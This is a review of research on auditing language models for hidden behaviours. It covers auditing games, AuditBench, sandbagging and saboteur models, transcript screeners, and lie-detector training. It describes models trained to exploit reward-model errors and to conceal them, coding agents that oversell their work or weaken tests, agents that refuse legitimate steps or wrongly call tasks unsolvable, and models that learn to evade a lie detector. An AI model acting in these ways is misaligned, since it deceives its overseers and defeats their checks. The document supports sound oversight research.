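Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these settings. When the agent had access to all the data, it mostly searched the fine-tuning data, although the documents describing the biases were in the pretraining text. An NLA could direct the agent to the right idea. When the agent succeeded without access to any data, it typically provoked one of the odd habits and then found explanations that linked that habit to known reward-model biases.

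A success rate of 12% to 15% is a large improvement, but an auditor would need several runs. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

The grading may also have favoured NLAs somewhat. The researchers found that an earlier rubric undervalued reports that cited evidence from the model's internals, so they extended it to give credit for that evidence. The change is reasonable, but it mostly benefits agents that have tools for reading internals.

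The verbaliser also had an advantage: it started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned from the documents about the biases. It may have drawn on this knowledge instead of reading everything from the activation. This matters little to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the target either way. The choice of layer mattered more, since NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting reward models.

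Success on a planted objective may not carry over to ordinary behaviour, or even to other planted objectives. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that some tools that work well by themselves fail to help an agent. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

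An agent read each transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would substantially alter the behaviour. NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. On Gemma, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across different limits on how much the agent could use each one.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes planted behaviour easier to find because it produces concepts that don't belong in the conversation, such as reward models when the user asks for a recipe. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so the agent needs to know which part matters. NLA explanations usually mentioned both that part and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect.

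## Testing whether inspection tools help an investigator

A tool can describe a model accurately without helping anyone find out what is wrong with it. Researchers use an *auditing game* to test whether a tool helps. A red team trains a hidden trait into a model, and investigators who don't know the trait examine the model and report what they think it is. Because the red team knows the trait, it can grade the reports, which nobody can do in an audit of an ordinary model. The studies that gave investigator agents the Activation Difference Lens or natural language autoencoders were auditing games.

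The value of a tool in such a game is its *uplift*:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Uplift can be negative, because a tool can waste an investigator's time or suggest the wrong idea.

### The hidden-objective game of 2025

The game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) used human investigators. The red team began with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a list of 52 invented errors in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained the model on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It exploited the other five as well. The 52 habits have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the red team concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit this objective.

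Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and to a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the red team told them about one of the model's 52 habits. The teams then had to explain that habit's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the habits to errors in reward models and identify all 52.

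Three teams succeeded. The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its odd answers, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), used prompts that got around its training to conceal, and examined the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The winners made the most progress when they found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

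The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, and Anthropic calls that access crucial. This is plausible, but four teams are too few to establish it. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team without the data.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that might have concerning behaviours, then browsed the autoencoder's active latents and found one that fired on text about reward-model errors. Anthropic found the incriminating documents just as well by using the same sentence for a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The success therefore may not show that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

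The autoencoder did better when the investigation started from an odd answer. A semantic search using the model's chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. The latents active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. So an auditor who notices a strange habit but has no theory about it could learn something from the autoencoder that a search of the data would miss.

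However, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the autoencoder in this game had been trained on the red team's own documents. They rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and used a standard autoencoder instead. One latent fired both when the model exploited the errors and when it processed the documents about them. But in the original Llama, this latent responded mainly to technical and scientific text. They don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

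Two prompting techniques made the original model mention reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the replica. The two models differ in several ways, including how their makers trained them to conceal the objective, so a tool's success on one is weak evidence that it will work on the other.

### Why human games are hard to repeat

Investigators can't replay a game once they know the answer, so testing each new tool requires new investigators or a new model. Investigators also differ in skill. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

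By a rough calculation, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% (95% interval). If a tool raised the success rate from 35% to 58%, researchers would need over 70 teams with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Each team also needs a lot of time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of three or four people to find which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities in tests. The team had 160 person-hours for a first phase and 80 for a second, which is six working weeks in total for one person. It classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

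False alarms were the main problem. In the first phase, the investigators flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had given benign models harmless quirks as decoys, such as frequent use of double negatives. Simple classifiers on the activations correctly flagged a sandbagger but also reacted to the decoys, so the investigators didn't know when to trust them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, counting those in a practice game, are not enough to estimate detection rates.

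Investigator agents make tests much easier to repeat, because researchers can start any number of copies from the same state. Anthropic gave an agent the 2025 game, with tools for chatting, searching the training data and reading latents. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel agents, the success rate rose to 42%. Semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so these success rates may not be representative.

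### How AuditBench works

One game can show only which tools work on one model. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and sent the same agent to investigate each of them many times:

1. **Plant a behaviour.** They chose 14, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes impossible tests by hard-coding the answers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour while playing a fictional assistant. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.
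2. **Train the model to conceal it.** An automated attacker tried to make the model confess, and another language model rewrote the confessions to remove the revealing parts. Under the weaker method, the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. Under the stronger one, training also penalised the original confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways to plant them and two ways to conceal them, this gives 56 models.
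3. **Investigate.** The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. It worked in 13 configurations: chat alone, or chat plus one of 12 tools. It stopped after writing 25,000 tokens.
4. **Guess.** The agent named ten possible behaviours. A language-model judge counted the run as a success if any of the ten matched the planted one.
5. **Repeat.** The agent made 16 runs for each model in each configuration, which comes to 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all.

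Early versions of many of the models with the stronger concealment training kept writing after the end of an answer and made up the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled and traced it to faulty training examples. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The results below come from the retrained models.

### Which tools raised the success rate

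The best tools prompted the model in ways that its concealment training might not have covered, such as having it continue a plain document or write the user's side of a conversation. In the *assisted* versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and gave the agent all the results.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Document continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
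| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between types of model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training. On this hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

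Assisted document continuation reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two types of document-trained model. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model trained to predict documents about its own behaviour will tend to write similar ones when it continues plain text, so the tool probably recovers some of the training data. It would be less useful on a model that learned a bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, because there would be no such documents to recover.

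Five tools read or altered the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest type of model, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, they made almost no difference when the concealment training was weaker, and lowered the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points when it was stronger.

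Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers tuned the tools. They adjusted settings on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker concealment training, and included those 12 in the main results. The tools may therefore look somewhat better on that half of the benchmark than they would on models not used for tuning.

The clearest success for sparse autoencoders involved a document-trained model that criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But this model was one of the 12 used for tuning, and other tools did better. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the assisted prompting tools succeeded in 15 each.

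Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model generated messages from users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the demonstration-trained version and 15 of 16 on the document-trained version.

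### When evidence doesn't lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. A judge that knew the planted behaviour read each tool's output and decided whether it contained strong evidence. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Roughly, the chance that a tool leads to the right answer is

P(success) = P(use) × P(evidence | use) × P(right hypothesis | evidence)

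Suppose an agent uses a tool in a third of its runs, the tool's output contains good evidence in 90% of those runs, and the agent draws the right conclusion from that evidence half the time. The tool then leads to success in only 15% of runs, even though a demonstration of its output would look excellent.

Agents often left useful tools unused, and in two-thirds of the runs where unassisted document continuation was available, they never tried it. The assisted version reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the unassisted version found them in only about 15% of runs. When agents could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved these problems by automatically producing varied inputs, and raised success rates by about 20 points without changing the underlying techniques.

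Misleading output hurt agents' performance even when they used a tool as intended. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to misconduct they had not learned, and agents followed these false leads. As a result, they scored 11 points lower than agents with only chat on the easiest type of model.

Petri's transcripts had a similar effect, because its standard tests concentrate on dramatic scenarios such as sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. As a result, the agents with Petri recognised a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Petri did help agents recognise when a model agreed with users' mistakes, which they did in 41 runs instead of 17.

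In other cases the agent saw good evidence but did not form a hypothesis from it. For the models that hard-coded answers to tests, the autoencoder identified latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing solutions that worked only for the listed tests.

Agents also misread evidence in plain English, so unclear labels can't be the whole explanation. Petri's summaries of another model described how it grew more and more enthusiastic over a conversation, which was exactly the planted behaviour. Agents read this as sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

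### What the success rates leave out

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an agent would succeed 40% of the time if each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right. Real guesses are not independent, but an overseer would still have to check ten leads to find the correct one. AuditBench also contains no benign models, so an agent never has to decide whether anything is wrong and is not penalized for false alarms. The sandbagging game suggests that that decision is often the hardest part.

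A planted behaviour must also be strong enough to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. The 95% interval for how much more often it did so than the original model also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. The screened models were built on Qwen3-14B, whereas the results above come from Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more often than the original Llama did. Still, an agent may fail on a model because the model rarely shows its planted behaviour, not because the tool is poor.

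Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift even with agents that might use tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They tested tools with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on behaviours that nobody had planted. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, again without any gain. The tools did change the agents' predictions, but misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones.

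That experiment tested prediction rather than open-ended investigation, and it excluded tools that alter the model or its input. So it doesn't rule out that better agents could close the gap on AuditBench.

A newer approach trains the model to report on itself, without an investigator. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights on many models with known behaviours. When researchers attach these weights to an unfamiliar model, the model should describe what it has learned. On AuditBench, the method outperformed every other tool in the comparison.

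The introspection adapter's reliability is less certain. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested one on seven hidden behaviours and found that its success ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and the fine-tuning setup. The paper proposes training a new adapter for each model on that model's own fine-tuning data instead. This works in more cases, but an outside auditor may not have the data.

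Scores from these studies don't always measure the same thing. *WaXup* (2026), which also trains models to report on themselves, asks each AuditBench model 50 questions and scores it by the share of answers that name the behaviour. If a model scores 10%, an investigator who submitted ten of its answers, chosen at random, as guesses would get at least one right about 65% of the time.

### From agents to people

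How much a tool helps an agent is only indirect evidence of how much it would help a person. Agents need help to vary their prompts, which an experienced auditor might do unaided. Anthropic also reports that its agents struggled to keep track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, and says this limits what experiments with agents can show about which tools would help human auditors. But an agent can read thousands of latent labels without getting tired, so a tool with long, noisy output could help agents and be useless to people.

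Agents and people also differ in what they choose to report. *How good are slop vestigators* gave agents the logs of a wiki where other AI agents had been leaving messages for one another, and asked each agent to write a report on what had happened. The study scored each report against one by human investigators, with 70% of the score based on coverage of the human findings and 30% on the quality of the summary. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%.

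GPT-6 Astra averaged only 38.4%. Its coverage rose by 6 points when it could write a longer report, so it had found some facts that it left out of the shorter one. The human report was the answer key, so a correct finding that the humans had missed received no credit. The agents also worked from a fixed set of logs, whereas human investigators often have to work out what evidence is missing.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person working with an automated agent. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign models. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them and wrote reports. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to classify the five models.

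The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model a probability below 50%. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Many of the other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour, which hid the difference in the averages. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

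In this game, the person drew the right conclusion from the evidence, which agents in AuditBench often failed to do. The test was easier than AuditBench in one respect, because the red team had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues also had only one auditor, and nobody attempted the task without the agent's transcripts, so we can't tell from the result how much the transcripts helped.

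Randomly assigning tools to people is the most direct way to measure how much they help human overseers, but none of these studies did so. A collection like AuditBench makes such an experiment more practical than it was in 2025. One person could investigate a model for each of the 14 behaviours, using a randomly chosen tool each time, as long as nobody revealed the answers before the end. Twenty auditors could then complete 280 investigations. Adding benign models would show how often each tool leads people to report a hidden behaviour that isn't there.

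## Screening thousands of cases with limited human time

In the sabotage experiment, one researcher used an automated agent's scores to decide which of about 2,100 transcripts to read first. Developers who want to check real use have far more transcripts to review. They can use a *screener*, an automated classifier that picks out cases for people to read. A screener saves time, but people need to spend some of that time checking how often it is wrong.

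### The screening protocol

A careful screening project has seven steps:

1. Define the behaviour, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Write a *rubric*, a set of instructions for deciding whether a case shows the behaviour.
3. Have people label a sample of cases by hand.
4. Run the screener on the same sample and count its mistakes.
5. Run it on everything.
6. Read the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.
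7. Revise the rubric to fix the mistakes, and test it on newly labelled cases.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure, based on practice at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart and other evaluators. It advises researchers to read some transcripts before settling on a precise question, which many are tempted to skip.

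Even defining the behavior to screen for can be hard. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, points out that people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy. If two people would label the same transcript differently, no screener can match both labels.

### Inspect Scout: did the agent fail or refuse?

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their procedure with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. Several models had scored unexpectedly low on hacking challenges, so the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous".

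The researchers' first screener searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It missed many refusals because models refuse in many ways. They replaced it with a language model and a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. In an early test on ten transcripts, the language model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt.

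To test a screener, researchers commonly compute two numbers from hand-labelled cases. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the screener flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 400 labelled transcripts, the refusal screener had an F1 of 0.998 and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. These scores are excellent, but the paper reports them for Sonnet 4 after naming GPT-5 as the screener. This matters because Dubois and colleagues advise retesting a screener whenever the model behind it changes.

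While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and tested the new definition on the same labelled set. A fresh sample would have been better, because the labelled set had already helped shape the definition and was no longer an independent test of it.

For each transcript, Scout shows the screener's verdict, a short explanation and the numbers of the supporting messages, such as a refusal at message 3 and a reversal at message 7. If people have labelled some of the transcripts, Scout also compares their labels with the screener's. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made screeners for refusals, signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and calls to missing tools.

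*Transect* (2026) builds on Scout to analyse long runs in which an agent delegates work to other agents. Reviewers can still inspect only what the original logs recorded.

### Writing a rubric that a model can follow

Dubois and colleagues give several pieces of practical advice:

- Define every category, and include examples on both sides of each boundary.
- Ask for an explanation and a cited passage. Language models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and a citation makes this easy to check.
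- Offer an "other" category, which can bring up cases that nobody expected.
- Split long transcripts, because models tend to overlook material in the middle.
- Put everything that affects a verdict in the rubric itself, so that people and the screener apply the same definitions.

They also suggest that breaking a complicated score into simpler ones may make it more reliable, but note that findings differ. The research organisation RAND compared this method with four other ways of grading with language models, using four sets of expert-graded material. Grading with a single rubric reduced error the most. The material included essays and biology answers, which are much shorter than an agent's transcript, so developers should test both approaches on their own cases.

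Even with a good rubric, a screener is not as reliable as a person. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that Scout screeners broadly agreed with human raters but were not equivalent to them, and recommended using the screeners to decide which transcripts people should read first.

### Docent: checking how an analysis reached its answer

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, originally helped users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a rubric. As Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* explains, an agent sampled transcripts, drafted a rubric and asked the user about edge cases. The rubric and the conversation appeared side by side on the screen.

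Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to work. Users now tell a coding agent what they want to learn, and the agent writes an *analysis plan*. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that people are shown the plan because coding agents can misread data or pick convenient examples without anyone noticing from the final answer.

A plan contains query steps, which select, group and count records, and reading steps, in which a language model applies a prompt to the selected records. The user can see each query, the full prompt and the required answer format before the reading starts. Afterwards, Docent shows a table of results, with links from the model's claims to the passages it cites.

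In Transluce's demonstration, a query selected 200 successful runs on a coding benchmark, and a language model checked each one for cheating. Anyone who reads the query can see that it excludes failed runs, so the result is the rate of cheating among successful runs, which could differ a lot from the rate among all runs. However, Transluce's *Analysis Plans* says that users can choose to approve reading steps automatically, in which case a mistake in the plan may go unnoticed.

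### Screening 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by Transluce, applied most of the screening protocol to 8,600 real coding sessions. The researchers looked for *overselling*, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a check without the user's permission.

The rubrics settle many borderline cases in advance. An agent that edits a failing test has evaded a check if the edit removes the assertion that failed, but not if the edit fixes a real fault in the test. A general instruction to "just get it done" doesn't count as permission to skip a review. An agent that bypasses a check has evaded it, even if it runs the check later.

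Claude Fable drafted each rubric from a description and annotated transcripts, and the researchers revised it by hand. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set of human labels. A second language model then argued against every severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

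The researchers found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset and severe overselling in 1.8%. Most of the checking was designed to remove false alarms and did less to find missed cases, so the true rates could be higher. They also say lies by omission were hard to detect, because a reader has to check the whole transcript for something that isn't there.

The figure for monitor evasion also depends on whose sessions the dataset contains. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit rules about code review, and an agent can evade a review only in a session that requires one.

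### How much reading a screener saves

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, and 0.5% of them are bad. Its screener catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Bad | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each takes 203 hours, compared with 8,333 hours for reading all of them. The screener wrongly flags only 2% of the fine transcripts, but there are 199 fine transcripts for every bad one, so only 18% of the flagged transcripts are bad.

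The developer could lower the score at which the screener flags a transcript. Suppose it then catches 99% of the bad transcripts but wrongly flags 10% of the fine ones. People would have to read 10,445 transcripts, and would spend 667 more hours to find 45 more bad ones. That is about 15 hours per additional case, compared with 27 minutes per case at the original setting. The extra reading makes sense if one missed case could do great harm, but not if the developer only wants a rough idea of how common the behaviour is.

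### Correcting the measured rate

The share of transcripts that a screener flags is not the share that are bad. Let p be the true share of bad transcripts, s the share of bad ones that the screener flags and f the share of fine ones that it flags. The share it flags overall is

q = s p + f (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, p = (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.5%. Without the correction, the developer would report 2.44%, nearly five times the corrected rate.

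The correction is sensitive to errors in f when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the screener flagged 20 of the 1,000 fine transcripts the developer used to estimate f. The 95% interval for f runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The formula gives a true rate of 1.4% if f is 1.2%, and a negative rate if f is above 2.44%.

People can avoid this problem by reading all the flagged transcripts. They would then know that 450 are bad and could estimate the total number of bad transcripts as 450 / s, which is 500, without knowing f. They would still need to estimate s. If the screener caught 45 of 50 known bad cases, the 95% interval for s is about 78% to 97%, which puts the total between about 465 and 575.

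You would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 50 bad cases. For rare behaviours, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader screener first and labelling what it flags, or using synthetic examples. Both methods save time but can make the screener's sensitivity, s, look too high. Cases that one screener found are probably easier for another to find, and synthetic examples may be more obvious than real ones.

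Some evaluators report only the cases they have confirmed. The US standards agency NIST had people check every instance of successful cheating it reported from tests of AI agents. It warns that its screening may have missed other cases and asks readers to treat the figures as what its current tool detected.

### Why a clean sample is weak reassurance

Suppose people read a random 1,000 of the 97,560 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong. If the unflagged transcripts include M bad ones, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

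(1 − 1,000 / 97,560)^M

This falls below 5% only when M exceeds about 290. After 83 hours of reading without finding a problem, the developer still can't rule out roughly 290 misses at the usual 95% level. With 290 misses, the screener would have caught only 61% of the bad transcripts rather than 90%.

In the example there are 50 misses, and the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. To rule out more than 50 misses, people would have to read about 5,700 unflagged transcripts and find no misses, which would take about 475 hours. But with 50 misses present, a sample of that size would contain about three on average.

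The sample is still worth reading because it can reveal a serious failure. If the screener had missed 1,000 bad transcripts, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include several, and the developer could use them to find what the rubric had left out.

### Dividing human time

How much to read depends on what the developer will do with the results. If every bad transcript needs a response, such as repairing code that an agent merged without review, people have to read all 2,440 flagged cases. If the developer only needs to estimate how many are bad, a random sample of 600 would be enough. Reading it would take 50 hours and give an estimate accurate to within about 66 transcripts. The developer could spend the 153 hours this saves on about 300 careful half-hour reviews.

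Whether careful reviews are worth the time depends on how often quick readers make the same mistake. Suppose, again as an invented example, that 20% of flagged cases are bad and the developer has 100 hours:

- Five-minute readings give 1,200 labels, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.
- Half-hour readings give 200 labels, with a standard error of about 3 points.

If quick readers overlook a quarter of the bad cases, their estimate will be close to 15% however many labels they add, even though the quick labels look better. The developer can detect these misses by having careful readers recheck a random sample of the quick readers' cases, including cases they marked as fine.

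Dubois and colleagues say that one careful person can label something objective, such as whether a tool call failed, but judgements about harm or tone need several people because they will often disagree. Ideally, the raters shouldn't see the screener's verdicts before labelling. Anyone who labels cases for a screener they built should do so in random order.

Careful readers can also concentrate on borderline cases. The screener in the study of coding sessions marks a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would go each way about half the time. Developers can run several models on the same cases and send people those where the verdicts differ.

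People must also choose whether to read cases at random or where they expect trouble. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that nearly reached a limit on messages or iterations, and successes that took suspiciously few iterations. They also advise reading extra cases from rare but important groups, such as conversations with people in a mental health crisis. Targeted reading finds more problems per hour, but a simple average over those cases would exaggerate how common the problems are.

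To get a fair total, the developer can divide the transcripts into groups and sample each at random. If group g has N(g) transcripts, and people read n(g) of them and find m(g) bad ones, the estimated total is

Σ N(g) × m(g) / n(g)

Suppose people take the 5,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest screener scores, read 500 of them and find four bad ones. That suggests about 40 misses among the 5,000. They then read 500 of the other 92,560 and find none. They have found four bad transcripts, while a random sample of 1,000 would probably have contained one or none. But they have learned less about the low-scoring group than they would have from a random sample, and that group could still contain about 550 misses.

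### ExCritique: finding faulty explanations in bulk

Targeted reading is easier with an interface that lets people combine several scores. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) built one for checking the explanations AI models give for their answers to questions about images. They first interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, one of whom said of current practice, "We usually sample examples, which is not very satisfactory." Automated quality scores could guide the sampling, but the interviewees also found those scores hard to interpret.

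ExCritique uses three scores from 0 to 1:

- *Visual fidelity* is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms.
- *Contrastiveness* measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives, after a program hides the answers themselves.
- *Concept attribution* is the share of the relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

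The user sees how each score is distributed across the dataset and a map that places similar examples near each other. Selecting a range of scores limits the map to examples in that range. For instance, a user could filter for wrong answers with high contrastiveness, then open one to see the image, the explanation and the evidence behind every score.

This also helps users find faults in the scores. In one example, a model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, but its explanation got a perfect score for concept attribution because it mentioned both animals.

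Hossain and colleagues tested ExCritique with 16 people, most of them PhD students. Each person spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style interface that gave the same information without interactive filters. Participants tried to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as possible. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the choice of dataset.

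| Average per person | ExCritique | Spreadsheet | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential issues found | 2.44 | 1.69 | 0.75 (0.04 to 1.47) |
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 | 0.69 (−0.71 to 2.09) |

Participants found more potential issues with ExCritique (p = 0.04), although there was no clear increase in the number of examples they opened. They also felt they understood the explanations and scores better. They rated the two interfaces similarly on usability and workload.

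The study is encouraging but doesn't establish that ExCritique makes people more accurate. The interval almost reaches zero, and the study counted every issue a participant raised, whether or not it was real. An interface that made people more suspicious could have produced the same result. Planting known faults in the data would show how many faults people find and how many false alarms they raise. Hossain and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with practice, but ten-minute sessions are too short to test that.

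### Sending suspicious answers to better reviewers

Developers can also use a screener during training to decide who labels each answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this at FAR.AI, a research organisation. They call the method SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors:

1. Reliable but expensive reviewers label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
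2. Researchers train a simple classifier on the model's middle-layer activations to tell the two apart. This is the lie detector.
3. The detector scores the remaining answers. Flagged answers go to the expensive reviewers, and the rest go to cheap ones whom a plausible lie can fool.
4. Researchers use the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

The researchers simulated the reviewers with fixed rewards R: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. The probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

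P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

so an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12%.

This would need fewer expensive labels than checking answers at random if the model never adapted to the detector. But training rewards undetected lies more than the truth. A model can respond by becoming honest or by lying in ways the detector misses, and Cundy and Gleave observed both. Some models trained with a form of reinforcement learning that let them try out new answers learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time.

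Models became honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training strongly penalised departures from the original model. The penalised objective is

J = R − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original and β sets the strength of the penalty. A method that learns from fixed pairs of answers, and so gives the model less room to explore, kept deception below 25% at realistic catch rates.

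The same risk arises if developers just show a "deception alarm" to reviewers who are labeling training data. Cundy and Gleave point out that this setup is equivalent to SOLiD with the same people acting as both the cheap and the expensive reviewers.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested SOLiD on Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data. After training, 34% of the smallest model's answers were undetected lies, compared with 14% of the largest model's.

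The trend was hard to predict because larger reward models might have been better at learning the cheap reviewers' preference for undetected lies, as they were at lower catch rates. The larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which accounts for part of the improvement. An undetected lie in one answer out of seven is still a lot, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size.

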